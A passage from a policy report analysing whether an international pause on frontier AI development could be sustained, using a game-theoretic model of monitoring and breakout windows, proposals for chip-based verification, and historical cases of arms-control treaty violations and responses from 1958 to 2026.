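This is the deterrence bound. The participation bound limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056, because a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, and neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. The two bounds meet when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

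| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for it | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No, because racing is worth 1.0 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries would no longer choose to keep the agreement. Even before then, they might end up racing, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

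The monitoring in the table also protects less than it seems to. It makes a breakout a bad gamble, but a country that took the gamble anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month even at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for.

### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

Gan varied the example to see which conditions mattered most:

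| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of the control in an open race | 10.8 |
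| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, the model stops at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could catch up. Matched safety research instead cuts the chance of catastrophe under the pause, from 10% to 6.8% in Gan's illustration, without changing the follower's speed. This raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

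In the last row of the table, a follower only six months behind but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could never start at the basic monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost. A pause is even harder to sustain between two countries with equally capable models, because either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats. The agreement can then work only if a small lead isn't enough to win. If a breakout at the start of the pause would take 12 months to build a decisive lead, the agreement holds until month 12.4, but if it would take only six months, the agreement never holds.

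Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, so none of these dates is a forecast, and notes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The result also depends on treating a breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the same example, a leader that waited the full 36 months would fall behind but still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

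The perceived danger matters just as much. When Gan used the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader at first preferred losing to racing. Its threat to restart became credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement could hold only from then until month 10.4. A danger that fell mainly on the country breaking out would instead make a breakout easier to deter. If a lone breakout had a 34% chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 20%, T would fall to 2.5, the same as R, and deterring it would need no monitoring. *The Manhattan Trap* describes this kind of case.

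The time left to respond to a violation shrinks as computing power grows. A pause that also froze each country's stock of chips would prevent this, but governments would have to give up some chips they wanted for other uses. Without a freeze, a promise to keep inspections at their original level becomes less adequate every month.

### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

Chips that reported their own use could make monitoring cheaper and faster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it can do. In a verification-based agreement, governments would use the chips to check whether each country is following the rules, but a country could still break them. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would enforce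 the rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size until it passes safety checks. Changing the rules would take signatures from all or most of the participating governments.

Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement that only verifies compliance to be more stable in most cases than one that enforces it, even though enforcement seems safer because no government can simply walk away. If one country breaks a verification-based agreement, the other can see it and drop its own restrictions immediately. If a country secretly gets around enforced rules, its rival's chips stay locked. The rival then has to find its own way around the rules while the cheating country builds a lead, and the cheating country can refuse to sign any change that would unlock the rival's chips.

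They compare the two with a simple model. Restraint is worth 1, winning the race is worth W, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise the first country to defect wins with probability q. Restraint is stable if

W(1 − p)q < 1.

With W = 1.5 and p = 10%, the first defector would need at least a 74% chance of winning to make cheating worthwhile. Suppose its chance is 55% when the other side can respond at once and 80% when the other side must first unlock its chips. Cheating is then worth 0.74 under the verification-based agreement and 1.08 under the enforced one. The result is sensitive to W, since at W = 2 a 56% chance is enough. The model treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, which makes racing look worse than many governments would consider it.

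Because a verification-based agreement is easy to leave, both countries can immediately turn all their chips to the prohibited work if it collapses, and the race may be more dangerous than if they had never paused. Enforced rules are also better if breaking them for even a few hours could produce a decisive advantage, because the other side could not respond in time. Aarne and Petrie did not find such a rapid advantage plausible in April 2025. Their conclusion depends on that judgment and on the assumption that detection is almost immediate.

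Rivals would also have to trust the processor. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint work on verification could expose sensitive information or let one side insert a backdoor. One answer Aarne and Petrie suggest is to put two processors on each chip, one made by each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ.

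### How much the United States and China could verify

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues consider what the two countries could check. They think verification could widen the range of risks on which the governments can cooperate. The first task is to turn broad goals, such as developing AI responsibly, into specific claims that someone can check, such as "no training run at this site exceeded the agreed size."

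Claims could be checked in three complementary ways, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. These are not yet a finished system, and some of the mechanisms are more mature than others. Finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and companies. For now, this supports starting with narrow claims and working together on verification, well before either government stakes its security on a long pause.

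The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances, some of them with existing hardware, though others would need major investment first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by contrast, emphasizes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no equivalent test for finding harmful behavior before it occurs.

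These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different promises. Chips are physical, so inspectors can count them and look for large training runs. Confirming that a model is safe would be much harder. A cap on training is therefore a better basis for a reciprocal agreement than a promise to build only safe models, at least until inspectors can settle disputes about whether a model is safe.

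### Inspections that reveal too much

A government may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply, because the other side could use what it learns to attack or to win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not enough to give the other side such an advantage, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

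Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programs also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

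Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, since a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers and only intrusive inspections would have caught the switch. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

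AI is closer to the aircraft than to the battleships, because the same chips can serve customers, train a new model or run military software, and an inspector examining them closely might learn about all three. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might expose. Suppose inspections also exposed secrets worth 0.3 to each country, whether or not anybody cheated. Each would then gain only 1.2 from the pause, before subtracting the resources used for monitoring, and the agreement would last about 12 months instead of 18.9.

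In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed no other secrets, an agreement would be possible even between countries that respond slowly to cheating. With perfect monitoring, a country that discovers cheating is in the same position as if it had never signed, since it would have responded just as slowly then. This result covers only delays that would exist without an agreement. A pause can add to them, because a country that has stopped its research needs time to restart. One month of restart delay shortened Gan's agreement by about four months.

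Negotiators have sometimes found ways to show compliance without revealing much else. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realized it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 worked because American negotiators had settled for access to a single production facility, with a sensor to detect whether missiles leaving it were of the banned type. A processor that reported only whether a training run had exceeded a limit would be a similar solution for AI. Governments could also give a third party full access and let it report only whether each side was complying, but both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and keep their secrets.

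*The Manhattan Trap* offers another reply, based on the idea in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) that arms control is easiest when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. A project to build superintelligence might meet both, because it would need the largest data centers and nobody would yet depend on the result. Satellites could detect the construction, and governments could keep training sites separate from military computers. The stakes are also high enough that governments might accept losing some secrets.

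This is a good answer for a project that needs new buildings, but it is less reassuring about the breakout in Gan's model, where a country secretly diverts chips it already has to forbidden research and satellite images would show nothing new. *The Manhattan Trap* itself acknowledges that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or get the same results from much smaller runs.

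### Less room to forgive

A patient tit-for-tat player with the standard payoffs can forgive up to one lapse in three. In a race that someone can win, the share it can forgive shrinks as the response window gets shorter. The table applies this to Gan's example, assuming both countries pay for the most monitoring they would accept. The last column gives the share of true findings that the leader could leave unanswered without making a breakout worthwhile.

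| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Chance of catching a breakout in time | Share of findings the leader could overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 49% | 35% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 43% | 27% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 38% | 16% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 33% | 2% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 27% | None |

Waiting for confirmation has a similar effect. If the leader restarted only after a second finding, deterrence would require three times as much monitoring, and at the basic cost the agreement could never start. With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement could start but would last less than six months, instead of 31.8 months.

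Gan assumes every finding is true, so these figures leave out the harm from false alarms, which is also greater in this setting. If the monitoring system wrongly accused a compliant country once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one false alarm during a 36-month pause would be 26%. If the other country restarted its research in response, each would get 1.0 instead of 2.5, and they might have no chance to return to restraint before somebody won.

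A leader facing an uncertain alarm has good reason to hesitate. It loses 1.5 if it restarts against an innocent follower, but only 0.4 (1.0 minus 0.6) if it fails to answer a real breakout. It should therefore restart only if it is at least 79% sure that the breakout is real. With alarms as unreliable as those in the earlier example, that would take three independent ones. If they arrived two months apart, starting two months into the breakout, the third would come after six months. That would be early enough if the breakout began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began in month 24. A follower that understood this might expect to finish before the leader was sure enough to restart.

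Settling suspicions quickly is therefore more useful than a general willingness to forgive. An accused country could open the disputed site within days. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught in a violation could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. The accusing country could prepare its own research program to restart, so that it loses less time if the alarm proves true. It would have to do this openly and within agreed limits, because secret preparations could look like a breakout of its own.

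## After a treaty violation: pressure, suspension or withdrawal

In Gan's model, a country that detects a breakout either restarts its own research or loses. Governments that catch each other breaking treaties usually have more choices. They can demand an explanation, withhold something the other side wants, suspend part of the treaty or leave it. Since 1958 the United States and its rivals have tried nearly all of these in disputes over nuclear and biological weapons, with very uneven results.

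### What the law allows

The main rule is Article 60 of the United Nations' 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. If one party to a treaty between two parties commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts most of it as customary law.

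Treaties with many parties are harder to suspend. The other parties can suspend one if they all agree, and a party that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own obligations. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. If six countries capped their training runs and one broke the cap, each of the other five could stop observing it, even toward the four that had complied.

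The convention also limits these rights. A government that learns of a breach and acts as if it had accepted it can lose the right to invoke the breach, so a government that chooses to wait before responding has reason to protest on the record. No breach justifies suspending the protections that humanitarian treaties give people, such as the ban on reprisals against prisoners.

A countermeasure is a milder remedy. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow an injured state to temporarily stop performing one of its own obligations toward the violator. The state may do this only to bring the violator back into compliance, and should do it in a way that lets it resume performance later. Chatham House notes that lawyers generally regard this right as part of customary law.

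Countermeasures must also be proportionate, and courts don't judge this only by the size of the losses. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* discusses two cases. In one, France refused to let Pan Am change to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. A tribunal accepted this harsher response because an important principle was at stake. In the other, Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia unilaterally diverted the river. The International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

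According to a legal commentary hosted by ILSA, an association of law students, a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one. This is a problem for AI safety commitments because responding in kind may expose the public to a model without safeguards. But a government needs no legal excuse for pressure that breaks no obligation, such as refusing to sign a new agreement.

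| Step | What must have happened first | Effect on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful pressure, such as refusing a new agreement | Nothing | None |
| Countermeasure | A breach | The injured side stops performing some obligation for a time |
| Suspension under Article 60 | A material breach | Some or all obligations stop until the parties resume them |
| Termination under Article 60 | A material breach | The treaty ends |
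| Withdrawal under the treaty's own terms | Usually a threat to the country's "supreme interests", then a notice period | The treaty ends for that country |

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The first case was never a treaty, so it is closer to most AI commitments than the others are. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that Eastern and Western experts met that summer to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three hurried through a last round of tests that autumn. The Soviet Union set off two more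 explosions in early November, after talks on a permanent ban had begun. Eisenhower said that these released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it anyway.

American suspicion then turned to secret underground tests. New data wrongly suggested that experts had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell such tests from earthquakes. Critics of the moratorium devised elaborate theories of how the Soviet Union could evade a ban. By August 1961 a scientific panel had found that the available intelligence did not show whether the Soviet Union was testing secretly. Brown, a senior Pentagon official, nevertheless wrote that the Defense Department wanted to resume underground tests as soon as it was politically expedient. President Kennedy leaned the same way. *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council* (Bundy, 1961) records the president's view that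 "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", though the United Nations was a problem.

By then neither side's promise not to test was firm. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, had declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any tests in advance. The Soviet government had pledged not to test unless the Western powers did, according to a press report, *Atom Tests* (Papers Past). France, which had joined neither promise, exploded its first bomb in 1960. Between January 1960 and August 1961, the American laboratory at Los Alamos secretly conducted 35 experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. Eisenhower's government did not count these as weapons tests, but a Soviet official who learned of them might have.

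On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. The Soviet government blamed the "threatening attitude" of the United States and its allies over Berlin, according to Realtime 1960s' *Soviets to Resume Nuclear Tests, Claim to Have "Super-Bomb"*. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) also linked the decision to Berlin, where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared that his chances of extracting concessions had shrunk. Burr and Montford add that the Soviet military was pressing him to test. In all of these accounts, the agreement ended because of a dispute or pressure outside it, not because Khrushchev was responding to an American test.

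Kennedy first responded to renewed Soviet nuclear testing with a narrower program. His *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961) limited US tests to the laboratory and underground, where they would cause no fallout, and left open until September 9 an offer to end all tests that caused fallout. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union then conducted 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 before agreeing in 1963 to ban all but underground tests.

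The restrained American reply prevented some fallout for seven months but did not shorten the Soviet test series. It is hard to say whether a harsher reply would have. The Soviet Union conducted 31 tests in three months, so it had probably been preparing for some time, and it would have expected an American response.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against nuclear missiles so that neither superpower could hope to attack and then block the other's retaliation. Large radars were the slowest part of such a defense to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. If one side started building radars in the interior, the other would have years to respond.

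In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes most earlier disputes under the treaty as falling into gray areas, some of which the two sides settled by agreeing on definitions. The Krasnoyarsk case was much clearer. The radar stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and looked out across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

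The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but its own officials knew otherwise. Katayev (1986) conceded in an internal note that the building contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on two former Soviet experts to explain the choice of site. A lawful site in the far north had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defense minister and the General Staff chose a cheaper one inland and a cover story for it. The violation was deliberate and concealed, which makes it cheating, but its main purpose seems to have been to save money.

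American officials disagreed about how to respond. On July 6, 1988, President Reagan's advisers debated whether to call the radar a material breach, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. They all accepted that it was a serious violation. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wanted to declare a material breach first and work out the response afterwards, since "verification is worthless without compliance". Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the Soviets to a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again but has still committed a crime.

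Max Kampelman, an arms negotiator, objected that the words "material breach" would signal an intention to leave the treaty, which almost nobody in the room wanted. The military chiefs argued that an unfinished radar could not yet be a material breach. William Webster, the director of the CIA, thought it was one, but also thought the radar probably filled a gap in Soviet early warning. He expected Moscow to retaliate by challenging American radars in Greenland and England. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, warned that the Vienna Convention's procedures could tie up the United States for years.

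In *ABM Treaty Review*, Heiser, Tobey and Linhard of the National Security Council staff raised the more practical objection that reporters would ask what the United States intended to do about the breach, and it had no response ready. They also noted that the radar had not changed recently, since the Soviet Union had halted construction in October 1987. The three recommended a warning and a study of possible responses.

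Reagan followed roughly this course. In August the White House said that it would have to consider declaring a material breach (Reagan Library, 1988). The American delegation repeated the warning after a review of the treaty later that month (FAS, 1988). In December the administration said that it could not conclude new strategic arms agreements until the Soviet Union corrected the violation (Reagan Library, 1988). The United States remained in the ABM Treaty throughout.

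It also told Moscow exactly what would settle the matter. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie listed the parts to be removed, which were the two antennas and the two buildings that held them. They wanted to eliminate the radar's early-warning capability and restore the lead time the treaty was meant to provide. The power supply and some other structures could stay.

In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would keep to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. An internal Soviet options paper published by the National Security Archive lists almost the same trade as a last resort. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the condition in September 1989, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station had openly violated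 the treaty. By May 1990 workers had begun taking it down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*. The two countries signed a treaty cutting strategic weapons in 1991.

This is the clearest success for pressure without a reply in kind, but American pressure was not the only cause. It had achieved little before 1987. Krepon emphasizes that Gorbachev wanted and needed the new treaty, which gave Washington something to withhold. Shevardnadze gave that treaty as one of his reasons, and added that the admission gave Moscow the moral right to complain about the stations in Greenland and England. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted that the admission also removed an American argument for missile defenses. A leader who cared less about these things might have kept the radar, and a declaration of material breach in 1988 might have helped the Soviet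 officers who opposed dismantling it.

The ABM Treaty remained in force for more than a decade after the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build defenses against other countries' missiles. It used the treaty's six-month notice clause and did not allege a breach.

### Exceeding the SALT II limits

While the radar was still standing, the Reagan administration took the opposite course with SALT II, a 1979 agreement that capped each side's missile launchers and bombers. The Senate never ratified it, but in 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

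Reagan ended that policy in May 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986). He accused the Soviet Union of deploying the SS-25, its second new type of intercontinental missile when SALT II allowed only one, and of encrypting its test signals in ways that impeded verification. He also cited Krasnoyarsk, which concerned a different treaty. Satellites could photograph the SS-25, but whether it was "new" depended on technical comparisons with the older SS-13, and Moscow called it a modernized SS-13. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reported that the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the charges as "mythical" and "imaginary".

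Reagan had tried conciliation first, dismantling a missile submarine in 1985 to give Moscow more time. His reply in 1986 was also measured. The United States would exceed one limit late that year, when it equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, but Reagan said he would take into account any Soviet improvement before then. He promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union, or more warheads on ballistic missiles. American officials repeated this to Soviet officials at a special meeting in July, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

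The bomber arrived at its base in Texas on November 28 and took the United States over the limit of 1,320 launchers and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported that Gorbachev called this a "major mistake". But on December 5 his government announced that it would stay within the limits "for the time being". The JPRS's *Worldwide Report* (1987), an American collection of translated foreign news, includes the press conference that followed. A reporter asked why Moscow was making such a fuss over one bomber. Alexander Bessmertnykh, the deputy foreign minister, replied that there was "nothing particularly tragic" in it, and that the danger was a habit of breaking limits. He said that Moscow considered itself legally free to respond, and that how long it waited would depend on what the Americans did next.

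The decision therefore did not set off an arms race, and a year later the same two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. But the Soviet Union still kept the SS-25. The alleged violations were only part of Reagan's case. He also called SALT II "fundamentally flawed" because it allowed both sides to build up their nuclear forces, and Soviet compliance would not have resolved that objection.

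### The 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the ban, and it later identified the weapon as the 9M729. In 2018 American intelligence officials said they thought Russia had hidden the violation by testing the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for some missiles, and at short range from a mobile one. In their account, the tests together gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. The United States did not publish the underlying data, but its NATO allies accepted the conclusion.

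Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometers. In January 2019 it showed the launcher and the missile's container to foreign officers. American officials stayed away because seeing the container would not let them measure the missile's range. Russia also made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

For several years the United States responded much as it had over Krasnoyarsk, with protests and meetings of the treaty's commission. In 2017 it imposed sanctions on Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own, which the treaty allowed as long as the United States didn't test the missile. In December 2018 it declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to comply. In February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its obligations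 too. The treaty ended on August 2, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days later.

Russia kept the 9M729 missile. It offered not to deploy such missiles in regions where the United States had none, but NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed them. Russia abandoned that position in August 2025. Two months later, Ukrainian officials said that Russia was firing the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. If it did fly that far, the missile was never within the treaty's limits.

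Analysts still disagree about whether the United States withdrew to punish Russia's violation or because leaving the treaty suited it. Some American officials wanted to deploy the banned missiles in Asia, because China had never joined the treaty and had built a large arsenal of them. Krepon suggests that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away, and that the American withdrawal spread the blame and let both militaries have the weapons they wanted. He calls this speculative. If he is right, the two sides were close to a deadlock game, and threatening to end the treaty could hardly have deterred Russia, because Russia also wanted it to end.

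### New START and its expiry

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two sides verified compliance through up to 18 inspections a year, regular data exchanges and thousands of notifications. They paused inspections during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. It said Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working on equal terms. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. He promised to observe the numerical limits until the treaty expired.

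Putin had announced the suspension, so nobody needed satellite evidence to prove it. The United States called it legally invalid and responded with measures that closely followed the standard rules for countermeasures. It stopped sending Russia its regular data and most notifications, withheld information from missile tests and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. But it kept to the warhead limit, continued to announce missile launches under an older agreement, and said it would reverse the measures if Russia complied again.

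Russia did not, but the most important limit seems roughly to have held. The State Department reported in early 2025 that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit during much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times, but had made no large-scale increase. The department could not be more precise without inspections. Both sides ended up with less information, although each had withheld its own to restore the exchange.

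In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no agreement. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. Trump called for a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister said a few days later that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

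### A reply to tests that nobody had proved

On October 30, 2025, Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. The United States had not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, and neither Russia nor China had acknowledged one since the 1990s. Russia had just tested two nuclear-powered delivery systems, a cruise missile and a torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion.

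Trump then said in an interview that Russia and China were testing secretly. For some years, American reports had accused Russia of experiments that released small amounts of nuclear energy. In February 2026 a State Department official alleged more specifically that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020 and had tried to muffle its seismic signal. China denied it. The organization that runs the global network of test sensors said it had detected nothing consistent with a weapon test at the time of the alleged test, though a very small or muffled explosion can go undetected. The evidence was about as inconclusive as it had been in August 1961.

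The reply was unclear too. Days after the announcement, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests were "noncritical" explosions, which check a weapon's other parts without a nuclear chain reaction. The United States had done similar work for decades. Putin still told his officials to draft proposals on preparing for Russian tests. By the time New START expired, the United States had not set off a nuclear explosion under the order, but officials had not withdrawn it.

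An ambiguous threat like this can do harm before anyone carries it out, because rivals have to prepare for the worst it could mean. Carrying it out might also help rivals more than the United States. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped, compared with China's 45, so a general return to testing would let China collect data that the Americans already have.

### Why American restraint on biological weapons held

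In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without waiting for a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union was a founding member, and the convention had no provision for inspections.

The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons program in history. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization with tens of thousands of employees. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program, and a team of researchers showed that the victims had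 lived and worked downwind of the plant.

During the 1980s, the United States publicly accused Moscow of violating the convention. After the defection, it pressed Gorbachev and then Yeltsin in private. It did not rebuild its own arsenal even after it was sure of the violation, though Moscow had cheated on a far greater scale than at Krasnoyarsk and Article 60 would have given the United States strong grounds to suspend the convention.

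Nixon's reasons for giving up the weapons explain most of this. His advisers considered them unreliable because their effects depended on the weather and took days to appear. The United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and an American stockpile of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. An American program would also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. None of these reasons depended on Soviet compliance. The long uncertainty probably helped too, because an administration that wanted to rebuild the arsenal in the early 1980s would have had to justify it with disputed evidence.

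But the Soviet Union did not match American restraint. Many Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The historian Raymond Garthoff has suggested that the United States encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American program. If he is right, a deception meant to waste Soviet money helped undermine a commitment that the United States was keeping. Other accounts put more weight on ambitious Soviet biologists, who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would transform biological weapons.

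### Comparing the replies

| Case | Was the lapse proved? | Did the injured side value the limit for its own sake? | Was the reply proportionate? | Did the other side change its conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Secret tests, no; open resumption, yes | Opinion was divided | At first | Not until 1963 |
| Krasnoyarsk | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, after six years |
| SALT II | Disputed | No | Arguably | No |
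| INF Treaty | Yes, to NATO governments | Less and less | Lawful, but it ended the treaty | No |
| New START | Yes, Russia announced it | Yes, until near the end | Yes | No, though the numbers roughly held |
| 2025 testing order | No | Opinion was divided | Unclear | Russia considered preparations |
| Biological weapons | Only after many years | Yes | Milder than the law allowed | Only partly, under new leaders |

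How much the injured side valued a limit is a better guide to whether it stayed than how strong the proof of a violation was. Russia's suspension of New START was beyond doubt and still drew a mild response, while Trump ordered nuclear tests on evidence that the public could not check. The Reagan administration disliked SALT II and exceeded its limits over a disputed missile, but it kept the ABM Treaty despite an obvious violation. This reasoning may be circular, since a government's decision to stay is itself evidence that it valued the limit. But Reagan's objections to SALT II and Nixon's to biological weapons were on record before the decisions they explain.

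Proportionate replies seldom changed the other side's conduct, but they kept some restraints in place, such as the ABM Treaty in 1988 and the warhead limit after 2023. In the two cases where the accused side corrected a violation, at least in part, new leaders had come to power who wanted better relations with the West. Seven cases, nearly all between the same two countries, are not enough to show whether the replies would have failed without such leaders. The cases are consistent with Morrow's finding that governments in wartime rarely match a violation exactly.

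The Krasnoyarsk approach would suit some AI agreements. Like the radar, a very large data center takes a long time to build and is visible to satellites. An inspector could also specify a remedy for a violation, such as removing a certain number of chips. Secret research on existing chips is more like Biopreparat, which worked for years inside ordinary-looking laboratories. A trained model is also harder to eliminate than a radar, because a government that claims to have deleted the model may have kept a copy.

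Time is the greater difficulty. The United States could wait six years for the radar to come down because it had thousands of nuclear warheads and the radar had never operated. Its military chiefs did not consider the unfinished station militarily significant. In Gan's example, by contrast, the leader has at most a year to respond to a breakout. The patience that worked in 1988 is therefore reasonable after a missing report or a blocked inspection, but not after a secret training run that could decide the race.

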